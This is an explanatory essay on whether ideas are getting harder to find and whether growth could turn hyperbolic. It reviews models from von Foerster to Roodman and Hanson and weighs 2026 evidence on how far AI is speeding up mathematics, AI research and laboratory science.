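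"Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time" (2023) reports that the average disruptiveness score of papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field of science. The score for patents fell by roughly 80% to 90% between 1980 and 2010. The number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same, so their share shrank as the total grew (Science Media Centre Spain, 2023). On this evidence, there are now many more less disruptive papers for each highly disruptive one, much as each doubling of chip density takes more researchers.

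Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced most of this decline to gaps in the databases. If a paper has no references, B and O are both zero, so a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. The databases list many such works, especially older ones. The original study's averages included 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of 1, but a fault in plotting software left them out of its histograms. When Holst and colleagues removed these works, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

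They then checked the original documents for 100 papers and 100 patents that the databases listed without references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did cite earlier work. They concluded that the falling curves mostly reflect better record-keeping.

Even a few such works can have a large effect on the average. About 4.3% of the papers in the original data score exactly 1, which adds 0.043 to the average. Park and colleagues later cited an average score of 0.040 for a typical paper, which is about the same size.

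Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that Holst and colleagues had relied on a worse database for much of their analysis. About a fifth of the works that Park and colleagues could check in it were items such as editorials and obituaries rather than research. The database also included 456 *For Dummies* guides and several Dr. Seuss books. The original study's database contained 48 of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues checked by hand, and it had recorded the references correctly for 45 of them. This weakens the hand check as evidence against the original paper data, but it doesn't answer the check on patents.

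Park and colleagues also ran their critics' statistical model, which allows for works without references, on the original data. The score of papers still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, and the score of patents by 0.155 between 1980 and 2010. For comparison, they put the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one at 0.091. They stress that the decline is statistically significant, but almost any difference would be significant in a sample of 22 million papers.

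Each team is partly right. The original fall was about 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences, so only about a fifth of it remains after the adjustment. This comparison is rough because the adjustment also allows for other changes in citation habits. Park and colleagues count nearly 100 later studies that report some decline, several of which use text or economic data instead of citations. There has probably been a modest decline, but the figure of more than 90% is not a reliable measure of it.

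Even a real decline would be weak evidence about the pace of technology, because a paper that strengthens earlier work can be as useful as one that replaces it. Kelly and colleagues used patent text to identify breakthroughs and found that they came in waves rather than becoming steadily rarer.

### When research effort stops rising

Falling research productivity doesn't by itself slow growth. If research productivity halves every 13 years while research effort doubles, their product, the growth rate, stays constant and growth is exponential. *Draft for comment*, an online essay about Bloom and colleagues' work, argues that readers outside economics often miss this and assume that growth will stagnate if ideas get harder to find.

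The United States and other countries kept research effort rising by training more people and moving a larger share of workers into research. That share can't rise forever. Once it levels off, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population, and in Jones's model population growth then sets the long-run growth rate.

If the number of researchers stopped rising, growth would fade gradually. With a β of 3, close to Bloom and colleagues' result for the whole economy, TFP growth of 1% a year would fall to 0.5% after 33 years and 0.25% after a century. TFP would take 233 years to double instead of about 70. Progress in chips would fade sooner despite their low β, because their faster growth uses up ideas more quickly. Starting at 35% a year with a β of 0.2, their growth rate would halve in about 14 years.

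A shrinking number of researchers would have a more drastic effect. If the number fell by 1% a year in the same economy, TFP would never rise more than 59% above its starting level. The idea equation has no upper limit on knowledge, so this limit comes entirely from the loss of researchers.

Growth could accelerate even as ideas got harder to find if technology itself increased the number of effective researchers, either by supporting a larger population or by automating research. If that number grew in proportion to the level of technology, A, the flow of ideas would be proportional to A^(1+λ-β), and growth would be hyperbolic whenever λ exceeded β.

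## Has long-run growth been faster than exponential?

Before modern times, better technology probably increased the number of people who could look for ideas, because better farming fed more people. If this feedback was strong enough, population and output grew hyperbolically for thousands of years. Researchers have tested this by fitting curves to estimates that reach back into prehistory.

### Infinity on Friday the 13th

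The most famous of these curves comes from the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 - t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. The denominator reaches zero 87% of the way through 2026, on Friday 13 November, and N becomes infinite. Each doubling takes about half the time left before that date. The fit has a B of about 1.01 in the general growth equation, and it missed the estimates by about 7% on average.

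They explained this growth by cooperation. Fruit flies in a bottle compete for food, so their population grows more slowly as the bottle fills. People can work together against hunger and disease, so a larger population might grow faster than a small one. The human population had also stayed close to the curve through several technological revolutions. Von Foerster and colleagues therefore argued that food would not limit growth, and that our descendants would instead be "squeezed to death".

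The exact day was a joke. Joel Cohen, who studies populations at Rockefeller University, told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that von Foerster's paper gives a margin of 5.5 years either way. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, a historian's account based on von Foerster's archive, adds that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never publicly dropped the deadpan tone.

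*Time*'s *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not expect an infinite population and was using the equation as a warning. Rocha, a scientist who discussed the paper with him, gives the same account in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026). The original paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold population steady by cutting the average family to just over two children.

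### When the formula failed

About 8.3 billion people were alive when the date passed, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). The formula is wrong even allowing for its margin of error. If we move the predicted date of infinite population to 2032 and keep the other constants, the formula gives about 33 billion people today.

The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates of population.

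| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

Accounts differ on when the formula failed. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) puts the end of the close fit in the late 1970s, while MacEachern told Gibbs that it began to falter around 1993. Both dates can be right because the growth rate departed from the formula long before the total did. According to Roodman, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, when the formula gave only 1.7%. The formula reached 2.1% around 1980, but by then actual growth had fallen below 2%. The earlier, faster growth had pushed population above the formula's figure, and Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was still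 above it at the halfway point in 1994.

For about fifteen years after the growth rate fell below the formula's prediction, anyone who watched only the total would therefore have thought the formula still worked.

The formula failed because birth rates fell. Women had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to the United Nations figures that Roodman cites. Cohen criticizes von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing smaller families. The world has come close to the family size that the peoplo-stat would have imposed. Some governments used coercion, most notoriously China's, but most of the fall came from people's own choices. Nobody could have predicted this fall from the formula's good fit to two thousand years of data, because for nearly all of that time more food had meant more surviving children.

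### More people, more ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave hyperbolic growth a fuller theory. His model has three parts, which together form a loop.

In the model, food output depends on technology, A, and on the number of people, P, who farm a fixed amount of land. Output is A·P^α, with α below 1 because each additional farmer adds less than the one before.

Population then grows until each person has just enough to live on. This is Thomas Malthus's assumption, and it makes P proportional to A^(1/(1-α)). If α is two thirds, doubling A supports eight times as many people, and population grows three times as fast as technology.

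Finally, each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use each invention. Ten times as many people therefore produce ten times as many ideas, and technology grows at the rate g·P, where P is population and g is a constant.

Putting these together gives

growth rate of population = g/(1-α) · P

Population's growth rate is proportional to its size, so B is 1. For example, if ten million people improve technology by 0.01% a year and α is two thirds, population grows by 0.03% a year. With a hundred million people, technology improves by 0.1% a year and population grows by 0.3%.

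Kremer used population estimates that go back a million years. Roodman reports that Kremer estimated B at 1.22 in one version and 1.03 in another, both close to the theory's value of 1. Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. Technology should have advanced faster in regions with larger starting populations, and by 1500 the Old World was the most densely populated, followed by the Americas and then Australia. This evidence is useful because it doesn't rely on the shape of one world curve. But there are only a handful of regions, and the Old World also had more plants and animals that people could domesticate.

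The model is sensitive to Romer's assumption that each researcher stays as productive as ever. If ideas get harder to find, with the exponent β from the last section, B becomes 1 - β(1-α). With α at two thirds and β at 3, which is close to the estimate for the modern American economy, B is zero and growth is only exponential. The value of β in much earlier periods, such as the Bronze Age, is unknown.

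The second step of the loop no longer holds in rich countries, where incomes rose far above subsistence but parents had fewer children and spent more on educating each one. TechSpot reports that adding population figures up to 2023 weakens Kremer's link between population size and growth rate. The recent figures cover a short period, but they include the largest populations, so they count heavily in the fit.

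### Roodman's model of world output

World output is a better test than population for the modern period, because it also counts rising incomes. Roodman (2020) modelled gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He multiplied estimates of population by estimates of income per person, and set income per person in 10,000 BCE at a subsistence level of $400 a year. For most dates before 1500 nobody has an estimate of world income, so he assumed income rose in line with population.

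His equation for the growth rate has three parts:

growth rate = s·y^B + δ + random shock

Here y is gross world product, s and B have the same meaning as before, and δ is a constant that allows for decay, such as lost knowledge. The shocks can represent plagues, wars or lucky inventions. Each shock affects all later output, so an early plague can delay growth by centuries. The model therefore gives a range of possible histories instead of a single curve.

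Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means each doubling of world output raises the growth rate by about 46%. He simulated thousands of futures from 2019, and in half of them output reached infinity by 2047. The standard error on that date is eight years.

| Data used | B | Median year of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| World output from 10,000 BCE (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
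| Same, with the oldest figures cut by up to 63% | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Same, with the oldest figures raised by up to 172% | 0.62 | 2043 |
| World output from 1 million BCE | 0.63 | 2041 |
| World output from 1 million BCE, with yearly data after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| World population from 10,000 BCE | about 0.5 | 2175 |

The date for output hardly changes under these checks, but they are less demanding than they look. Two of them shift all the old figures in the same direction, by amounts that shrink smoothly towards the present. They do not test what happens if the figure for one crucial date is wrong.

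The model also failed some tests. When Roodman compared each observation with a fit to only the earlier data, output in the first century of the industrial revolution was well above the middle of the predicted range, and output since 1960 was well below it. The model worked badly when fitted to income per person instead of total output, with income reaching infinity by 6600 BCE in the typical simulation. With data going back a million years, the model gave a 98% chance that humanity would never take off. Roodman thinks we may have been lucky, but that the model is incomplete in any case.

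The forecast already looks too fast. If we ignore the shocks and the small decay term, a curve with a B of 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 grows by about 6.5% a year in 2019 and 8.7% in 2026. The world economy grows by about 3% a year. Starting from 3% in 2026 with the same B, the curve reaches infinity in about 2087, and that date will keep moving later as long as growth doesn't speed up.

### What Roodman infers

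Roodman does not predict infinite output, even though his fitted model gives odds of only about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that growth will never explode. He treats such results as a sign that the model has been pushed beyond the conditions it suits, and he names three things it leaves out. New ideas and investments take time to spread, which matters little at 1% growth a year but a great deal at 1% an hour. People would change how much they save and invest if growth became extreme. The economy also depends on a limited flow of energy from the sun and the earth's interior.

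To explore the last of these, he simulated an economy that uses up natural resources as it grows. Output rose steeply, then resources collapsed and output fell to zero. An accelerating economy can therefore crash without its output approaching infinity.

Economists usually expect world growth to settle at 2.5% a year or less this century, because population growth is slowing and poor countries will eventually catch up. Roodman's main conclusion is that this forecast relies too heavily on recent experience and should give more weight to large changes in either direction. He names AI as the most likely cause of a large rise in output.

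He also argues that acceleration is easier to explain than steady growth. If an economy doubles its workers, machines and technology, the extra workers and machines double output, and the better technology doubles it again. If people reinvest the same share of this fourfold output, each input grows twice as fast as before. Limited land and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas weaken this effect, but in his illustrative model they would not cancel it even if research productivity fell as fast as it has in America.

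That argument requires people to turn extra output into more of every input, including more people. They no longer do, which is also why the 1960 formula failed.

### A sequence of eras

A rising growth rate does not have to follow a smooth curve. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, treats history as a few long eras, each with its own constant growth rate.

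In the simplest version, total output is the sum of separate economies, and a fast-growing one can start too small to notice but eventually produce most of the total. Suppose one region produces 1% of the world's output and grows 3% a year, while the rest grows 0.1%. World growth is 0.13%. After 150 years, the region produces about 42% of the total and world growth is 1.3%, although neither part's growth rate has changed.

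Hanson fitted a sum of four exponentials to 54 estimates of world output since two million BCE. Its average error was 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But the sum has eight adjustable parameters to the hyperbola's three, so we should expect it to fit better.

One of the four terms had no obvious historical meaning. Hanson replaced the sum with a formula that lets the switch between eras be sudden or gradual, and three eras then fitted slightly better than the earlier four:

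| Era | Doubling time | Began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE |

By these estimates, farming replaced hunting quickly, perhaps because the two competed for the same land, but industry has taken over slowly. Hanson suggests that science was the core of the new economy. The number of scientific journals was already doubling about every 15 years from 1750, when world output took about a century to double.

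Each era in this version grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. Hanson calculated that if the pattern repeated, the next era would have a doubling time of one to three weeks. Several of his estimates of when that era might start fall between 2067 and 2120, but two others were 1976 and 1996, and no such era began in either year.

This forecast is a bold extrapolation from two or three transitions. Hanson tested his models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and predicting the next century. The sum of exponentials predicted 35-fold growth and the three-era version 22-fold, while output grew 37-fold. The three-era version, which Hanson prefers and which produces the forecast of weeks, was therefore less accurate.

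### Do we know how fast the ancient world grew?

All these models depend on ancient figures that may be little better than guesses. Garfinkel, who researches AI risk, examined their sources in a review, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book.

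He accepts that growth rose sharply in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but doubts that this continued a trend thousands of years old. In his view, a single transition from slow to fast growth fits the evidence at least as well. When he fitted the growth equation only to population figures up to 1700, the range for B was about -0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for exponential growth.

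Whether early population growth accelerated can depend on a guess about a single date. Kremer's population figures are about 4 million for 10,000 BCE, 170 million for 1 CE and 425 million for 1500. They imply that growth rose from 0.037% a year in the first ten thousand years to 0.061% in the next fifteen hundred. But if 255 million people were alive in 1 CE, 50% more than Kremer's figure, growth slowed from 0.042% a year in the first period to 0.034% in the second.

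Archaeologists can also estimate past populations by counting radiocarbon-dated remains, assuming that larger populations leave more of them. Garfinkel found that these records often show a burst of growth after a region took up intensive farming, which is weak evidence against smooth hyperbolic growth, though he admits that the records may be unreliable too. He also thinks that Kremer's model exaggerates the role of invention, since early farmers increased output largely by clearing land and spreading existing crops and animals.

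*The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, a newer paper by the physicist Yakovenko, gives Garfinkel some support. Using data from 10,000 BCE to 2023, Yakovenko found that population at first grew exponentially, multiplying by e about every 3,000 years. Growth then sped up gradually and became hyperbolic only around 1700. This differs greatly from von Foerster's single curve, but the gradual speeding-up before 1700 is also hard to reconcile with a single sudden transition.

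### The replies to Garfinkel

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments on Garfinkel's review. He agreed that the population figures for 1 to 1500 CE were too noisy to show acceleration, but thought discarding them should leave people more uncertain rather than more inclined to believe in a few sudden jumps. He argued that a model with three growth rates has more parameters than a hyperbola and fits the period after 1500 badly, and that historians' belief in distinct revolutions rests partly on the same kind of guesswork that Garfinkel distrusts.

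Christiano also argued that growth must have been slower at first, however bad the data. If population grew fivefold from 1 to 1700 CE, and had grown at the same rate since 10,000 BCE, it would have multiplied about 13,000-fold before year 1, which no one believes. Christiano recognised that this argument is weaker than it looks, because the fivefold figure includes the rapid growth after 1500. If population only doubled between 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase, which is quite possible.

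Garfinkel replied that farming and industrial societies differ in so many ways, including their energy sources, schooling and institutions, that a change in the pace of growth between them is unsurprising. Christiano answered that many separate causes would normally produce a gradual change, unless something made them all arrive together. Garfinkel thinks they arrived within a few centuries of each other, partly because some of them caused others.

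Roodman, commenting on the same review, objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1. Growth accelerates toward infinity for any B above zero, so evidence against 1 is not evidence against acceleration. This is a fair criticism of the conclusion, but Garfinkel's pre-1700 estimate does not clearly rule out zero either. Roodman also wanted critics to specify how random errors arise, because otherwise nobody can say how much better one curve fits than another.

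He conceded that growth may have sped up in episodes, since his own model had put the chance of output being as high as it was in 1820 at only about one in ten. But he denied that episodic growth makes the future any calmer. If growth in each of Hanson's eras is a hundred times as fast as in the last, and each era ends after a similar number of doublings, a few more eras would bring nearly infinite growth within a short time.

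The two sides disagree less than their argument suggests. Christiano's forecast from history was only "maybe, maybe not", and Garfinkel thought a single transition was not much more likely than noisy hyperbolic growth. The ancient data can't show which view is right.

### Two centuries of steady growth

The best data, from the countries with the most advanced technology, show no acceleration. American output per head has grown steadily since 1820, while growth in total output has slowed. The economic historian Angus Maddison, whose estimates Roodman used, found that world output grew by about 4.9% a year from 1950 to 1973 and 3.2% from 1973 to 2003. Output more than doubled between 1973 and 2003, so growth should have become much faster if it were following a hyperbolic path.

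This is a serious problem for the hyperbolic reading. Roodman acknowledges it and says steady growth could be either a pause of a century or two in a longer acceleration or the start of a slowdown. The hyperbolic model requires us to measure time by how much the economy has grown, and by that measure a two-century pause is long, though it is short beside twelve thousand years. World output has increased about a hundredfold since 1820, which is nearly seven of the fifteen or so doublings since 10,000 BCE, and the data are worst for the earlier doublings.

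Steady growth fits Hanson's theory better, since each of his eras has a constant growth rate. But in the version he prefers, industry's share is still rising, which pushes growth towards a doubling time of 6.3 years, or nearly 12% a year. The world economy has slowed to a doubling time of more than twenty years. His simpler model, a sum of exponentials, has a doubling time of 15 years, which is closer but still too fast.

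Garfinkel's hypothesis of a single transition fits the modern record most easily, because it implies that the growth rate rose once and then levelled off. But it doesn't explain why growth settled at its present rate, and another transition could happen.

Kremer's loop may explain why the acceleration stopped. While extra output fed extra people, the number of possible inventors rose with technology. Once families became smaller, that number stopped rising with technology, and rich countries kept growth going by moving a larger share of their workers into research. A return to hyperbolic growth would need another way for extra output to produce more inventors, such as AI that does research itself.

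## Is AI speeding up invention now?

Researchers have always been people, so the supply of research has depended on population and on how many people a country can train. AI could remove that limit. If a program can do a researcher's work, a laboratory can get more research by buying more computers, and it can pay for them with income from earlier inventions. Higher output would again lead to more inventors, as it did when better harvests fed more people, but within months instead of generations.

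Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, use older inventions to explain why it matters whether AI speeds up invention. The light bulb raised productivity growth only while people were still installing it. After that, output per hour stayed higher, but the light bulb no longer added to its growth. A microscope helps scientists make further discoveries, so its effect can last much longer. They call AI's effect on the innovation process a crucial open question.

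### What automated research would do to growth

Jones's idea equation, dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1-β), helps answer whether AI is speeding up invention. A low λ means that much research is duplicated, and a high β means that ideas quickly get harder to find.

Suppose machines do all the research, people still make all the goods, and a fixed share of output pays for the machines. Research effort then rises in proportion to technology, and growth speeds up only if λ, which measures how strongly the output of ideas responds to research effort, exceeds β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Bloom and colleagues' figures for the US economy as a whole put β near 3, and most estimates of λ are below 1. With those values, the added machines don't make up for ideas getting harder to find, and growth still fades.

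If machines also make the goods, including more machines, their number grows exponentially even if technology doesn't improve, so research effort does too. Each new idea then makes the machines multiply faster, and growth becomes hyperbolic however large β is.

Automating factories and building sites therefore matters as much as automating laboratories. But a single field could accelerate while the rest of the economy grew normally. For computer chips, β is only about 0.2, so chips that designed their own successors could improve at an accelerating rate. AI research may be similar, which is one reason to watch how far AI companies have automated their own work.

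### The slowest task

AI will probably master some research tasks long before others. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as the latest stage of automation that has been going on for at least 200 years. They combine this with the economist William Baumol's "cost disease", in which slowly improving industries take up a growing share of the economy, so that growth depends on whatever is essential but hard to improve.

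The same thing can happen in research. Suppose a team spends 50 days of a project reading, planning, coding and analysing data, and another 50 days growing cells and running instruments. An AI that does the desk work ten times faster cuts the project from 100 days to 55, so the team finishes 1.8 times as many projects a year. An AI that does the desk work instantly still leaves 50 days of laboratory work, so it can only double the team's output unless it can also work in the laboratory.

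| Share of the work that AI can do | Output if AI is 10 times as fast | Output if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

A team whose AI does half the work gains more by extending it to 80% than by making it infinitely fast.

Automation can therefore speed up research permanently only if people's share of the work keeps shrinking. In this example, once AI is instant, output is inversely proportional to that share, so a share that falls by 2% a year has the same effect as about 2% more researchers every year. If λ is 1 and β is 3, that eventually adds about two thirds of a percentage point to yearly growth. Halving people's share every five years would add more than four and a half points. If automation stopped at 95%, research would get a large one-off boost, and its growth would then depend on the number of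 human researchers again. Aghion and colleagues conclude that such bottlenecks can prevent explosive growth when AI automates the production of ideas.

Economists call such bottlenecks "weak links". Conversable Economist (2026), an economics blog, gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because of a faulty seal. Computing power is another example. According to *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, an essay by Charles Jones, a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive.

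Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a formula for the effect on the whole economy. If AI does some tasks with infinite productivity and nothing else changes, output multiplies by

(1 / (1 - s))^(σ/(1-σ))

Here s is those tasks' share of the economy. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential.

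Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so if σ is 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only 2%. Workers earn about two thirds of national income, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this pays for work that someone could do remotely on a computer. With σ at 0.3, their preferred value, automating all of that work would raise output by about 19%. With σ at 0.75, it would more than triple output. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on σ, which economists know only roughly.

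The 19% is also too low as a long-run figure, because the formula assumes that displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved to the work that people still do, and were as productive as the people already doing it, that work would have twice as much labour and the gain would rise to about 48%, with no extra machines. Few accountants would quickly become good electricians, so the true figure is probably between the two.

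### Mathematics and AI research in 2026

The clearest results of 2026 come from mathematics. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*). In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

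Mathematical proofs can be checked quickly if they are written in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Alpöge's Lean proof was 17 million lines long, but Lean's community certified it the next day, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The checking that holds up biologists hardly delays work in this form.

Famous open problems are better evidence of acceleration than lists of great inventions, because mathematicians chose them before anyone knew which would be solved. These two had been open for 80 and 167 years, and AI helped to settle both in about six months. But companies announce their successes and rarely their failed attempts. Counting how many problems from a fixed list are solved each year would measure the pace better.

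AI research is the next most favourable field, because most of its experiments run on computers. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested how efficiently models choose experiments. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran every experiment. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. Models' efficiency on these tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

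This result matters because AI companies are limited by computing power. A model that needs fewer experiments gets more out of it, which faster coding alone does not do. The test's main limitation is that the tasks had measurable answers and someone else had already chosen the questions.

Models do worse at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. *TASTE* estimates that human researchers would agree with the benchmark 77% of the time. This test has the opposite weakness, because it scores models only by agreement with people, so a model with better judgment than the researchers would also lose marks.

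### Google DeepMind's two answers

Benchmarks like these measure parts of research, but Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has reported on the whole process. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some components of the work while humans remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the laboratory's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, and Google attributed the new model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

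In late November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He made the remarks to the *Financial Times* and did not claim that the process runs on its own, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026).

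AI could be a major factor in its own progress without accelerating it. Chip density grew at a steady rate for decades only because companies kept adding researchers. If AI progress also gets harder, a laboratory might need a lot of help from AI just to keep its index rising at the old rate.

The two statements also used different evidence. Google's report relied on an index and on records of who did the work, while Kavukcuoglu pointed to faster launches. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but a company can release models more often by dividing the same progress into smaller steps. Google's parent company also plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year, which would speed up development even without self-improvement. The October report is better evidence, though it would not show any speedup in the few weeks since.

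Human time is still a bottleneck in coding. At Google, the share of code changes in which AI did about 75% or more of the work rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of all changes. If every change took the same amount of human time, freeing people from the other 12% would raise output by only 14%. The real gain is larger because guiding an AI usually takes less time than writing the code, but Google's figures do not show how much less.

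### Laboratory science

There is much less evidence from fields that depend on physical experiments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reported that the company's general-purpose models could design new proteins, a job that specialised biology models usually do. Some of the resulting proteins showed signs of binding to each of the five targets tested. About 11% of the designs bound, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, 2026), so a laboratory would have to make and test about nine designs for each success.

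That is a useful result, but binding to a target is an early step in drug development. A candidate must still prove safe and effective in animals and people, and designing the molecule by computer does not make patients in a trial recover faster. Better designs could speed up development indirectly if fewer candidates fail in trials.

AI's help with practical laboratory work has been harder to detect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Access to AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. The trial used models about a year and a half older than today's, and beginners may gain less than trained scientists, who know what to ask.

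The economist Alex Imas and his co-authors have estimated how much AI could increase output in different sciences if it took over all the nonphysical work. Their scenarios range from a doubling in some fields to a 15-fold increase in computer science and statistics, according to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026). In the simple 100-day model, output would double if half the work were physical and rise 15-fold if only about 7% were. These are scenarios rather than measurements, but a gap that large would make overall progress look much faster to a programmer than to a chemist.

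### Ten per cent or five?

People who work at AI companies tend to expect very fast economic growth. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects several of their forecasts. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says AI could push growth to about 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* raises the possibility of 30% or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean 100% growth a year, although the phrase doesn't specify how long each doubling would take.

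Moll and Imas think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline. They suggest starting with how much richer we expect to be and working out the growth rate from that.

| Growth per year | Size of the economy after 15 years | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times | Long-run American average per person |
| 4.7% | 2 times | Within Moll and Imas's baseline |
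| 10% | 4.2 times | Lower end of Amodei's range |
| 15% | 8.1 times | Upper end of Amodei's range |
| 30% | 51 times | Aschenbrenner |

The exercise makes 10% sound less plausible but doesn't disprove it. An eightfold increase in 15 years seems absurd partly because no large economy has done it, and the question is whether AI will change that.

Their stronger argument is about what double-digit growth would require. AI would have to automate work quickly across the whole economy. People would have to keep spending heavily on what machines produce, rather than on land, personal care and other things machines can't supply. Firms would need buyers for the extra output and would have to invest to produce it. Losses from AI-driven cyberattacks would have to stay small. And AI would have to automate research so thoroughly that technological progress sped up sharply.

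The second condition is Baumol's cost disease again. It is the most convincing obstacle because it has slowed the effect of every earlier wave of automation. But the conditions are related, so the list makes double-digit growth look less likely than it is. AI good enough to automate research would probably automate much other work too. Cyberattacks would also have to be extremely destructive to reduce growth from 10% to 5%.

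Moll and Imas suggest that AI insiders may be extrapolating from their immediate surroundings. AI has already changed programming dramatically, and people who spend their days among programmers could easily overestimate how fast it is changing hospitals or construction. Even a Fortune (2026) report on Bank of America's forecast of an AI productivity boom puts the present effect at 0.1%. The bank forecasts that the eventual effect could be ten times that, or about one percentage point.

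In Asterisk Magazine's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth, Tamay Besiroglu argues that growth has accelerated this way before, with farming and with industry, and that many countries have grown by more than 10% a year while catching up with richer ones. Catch-up growth shows that people can build factories and roads that quickly, but it is weak evidence of how fast anyone can invent, because those countries mostly copied existing technology.

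### Why the models disagree

Formal models differ as widely as informal forecasts. In Epoch AI's model, economic growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of economically useful tasks. Jones and Tonetti count 81% of the tasks on their list as automated by 2023, up from 33% in 1950, yet US growth stayed near 2% a year. The 30% and 81% have different baselines, because Epoch AI counts the tasks people do now and Jones and Tonetti count tasks people have always needed done. A forecast based on the share of tasks automated therefore means little unless readers know which tasks are included.

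Jones and Tonetti projected their model forward under two assumptions. If machines keep improving at the rate seen across American business, annual growth rises only to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, annual growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

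The difference comes from the strength of the feedback. In the slow version, 1% more output eventually funds enough research to raise output per person by 0.95%, so each round of the loop is slightly smaller than the last. In the fast version, the figure is 2.06%, so each round is larger. The slow version is just below the 1% threshold, and small changes in the assumptions could push it over, though the acceleration would still take many decades.

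Neither version is a reliable forecast. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT to list each industry's tasks and estimate when machines took them over. When they halved the estimated pace, the estimated advantage of machines over people in private business fell from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1. The fast version also starts with 4.2% growth in 2020, about twice the US growth rate since then.

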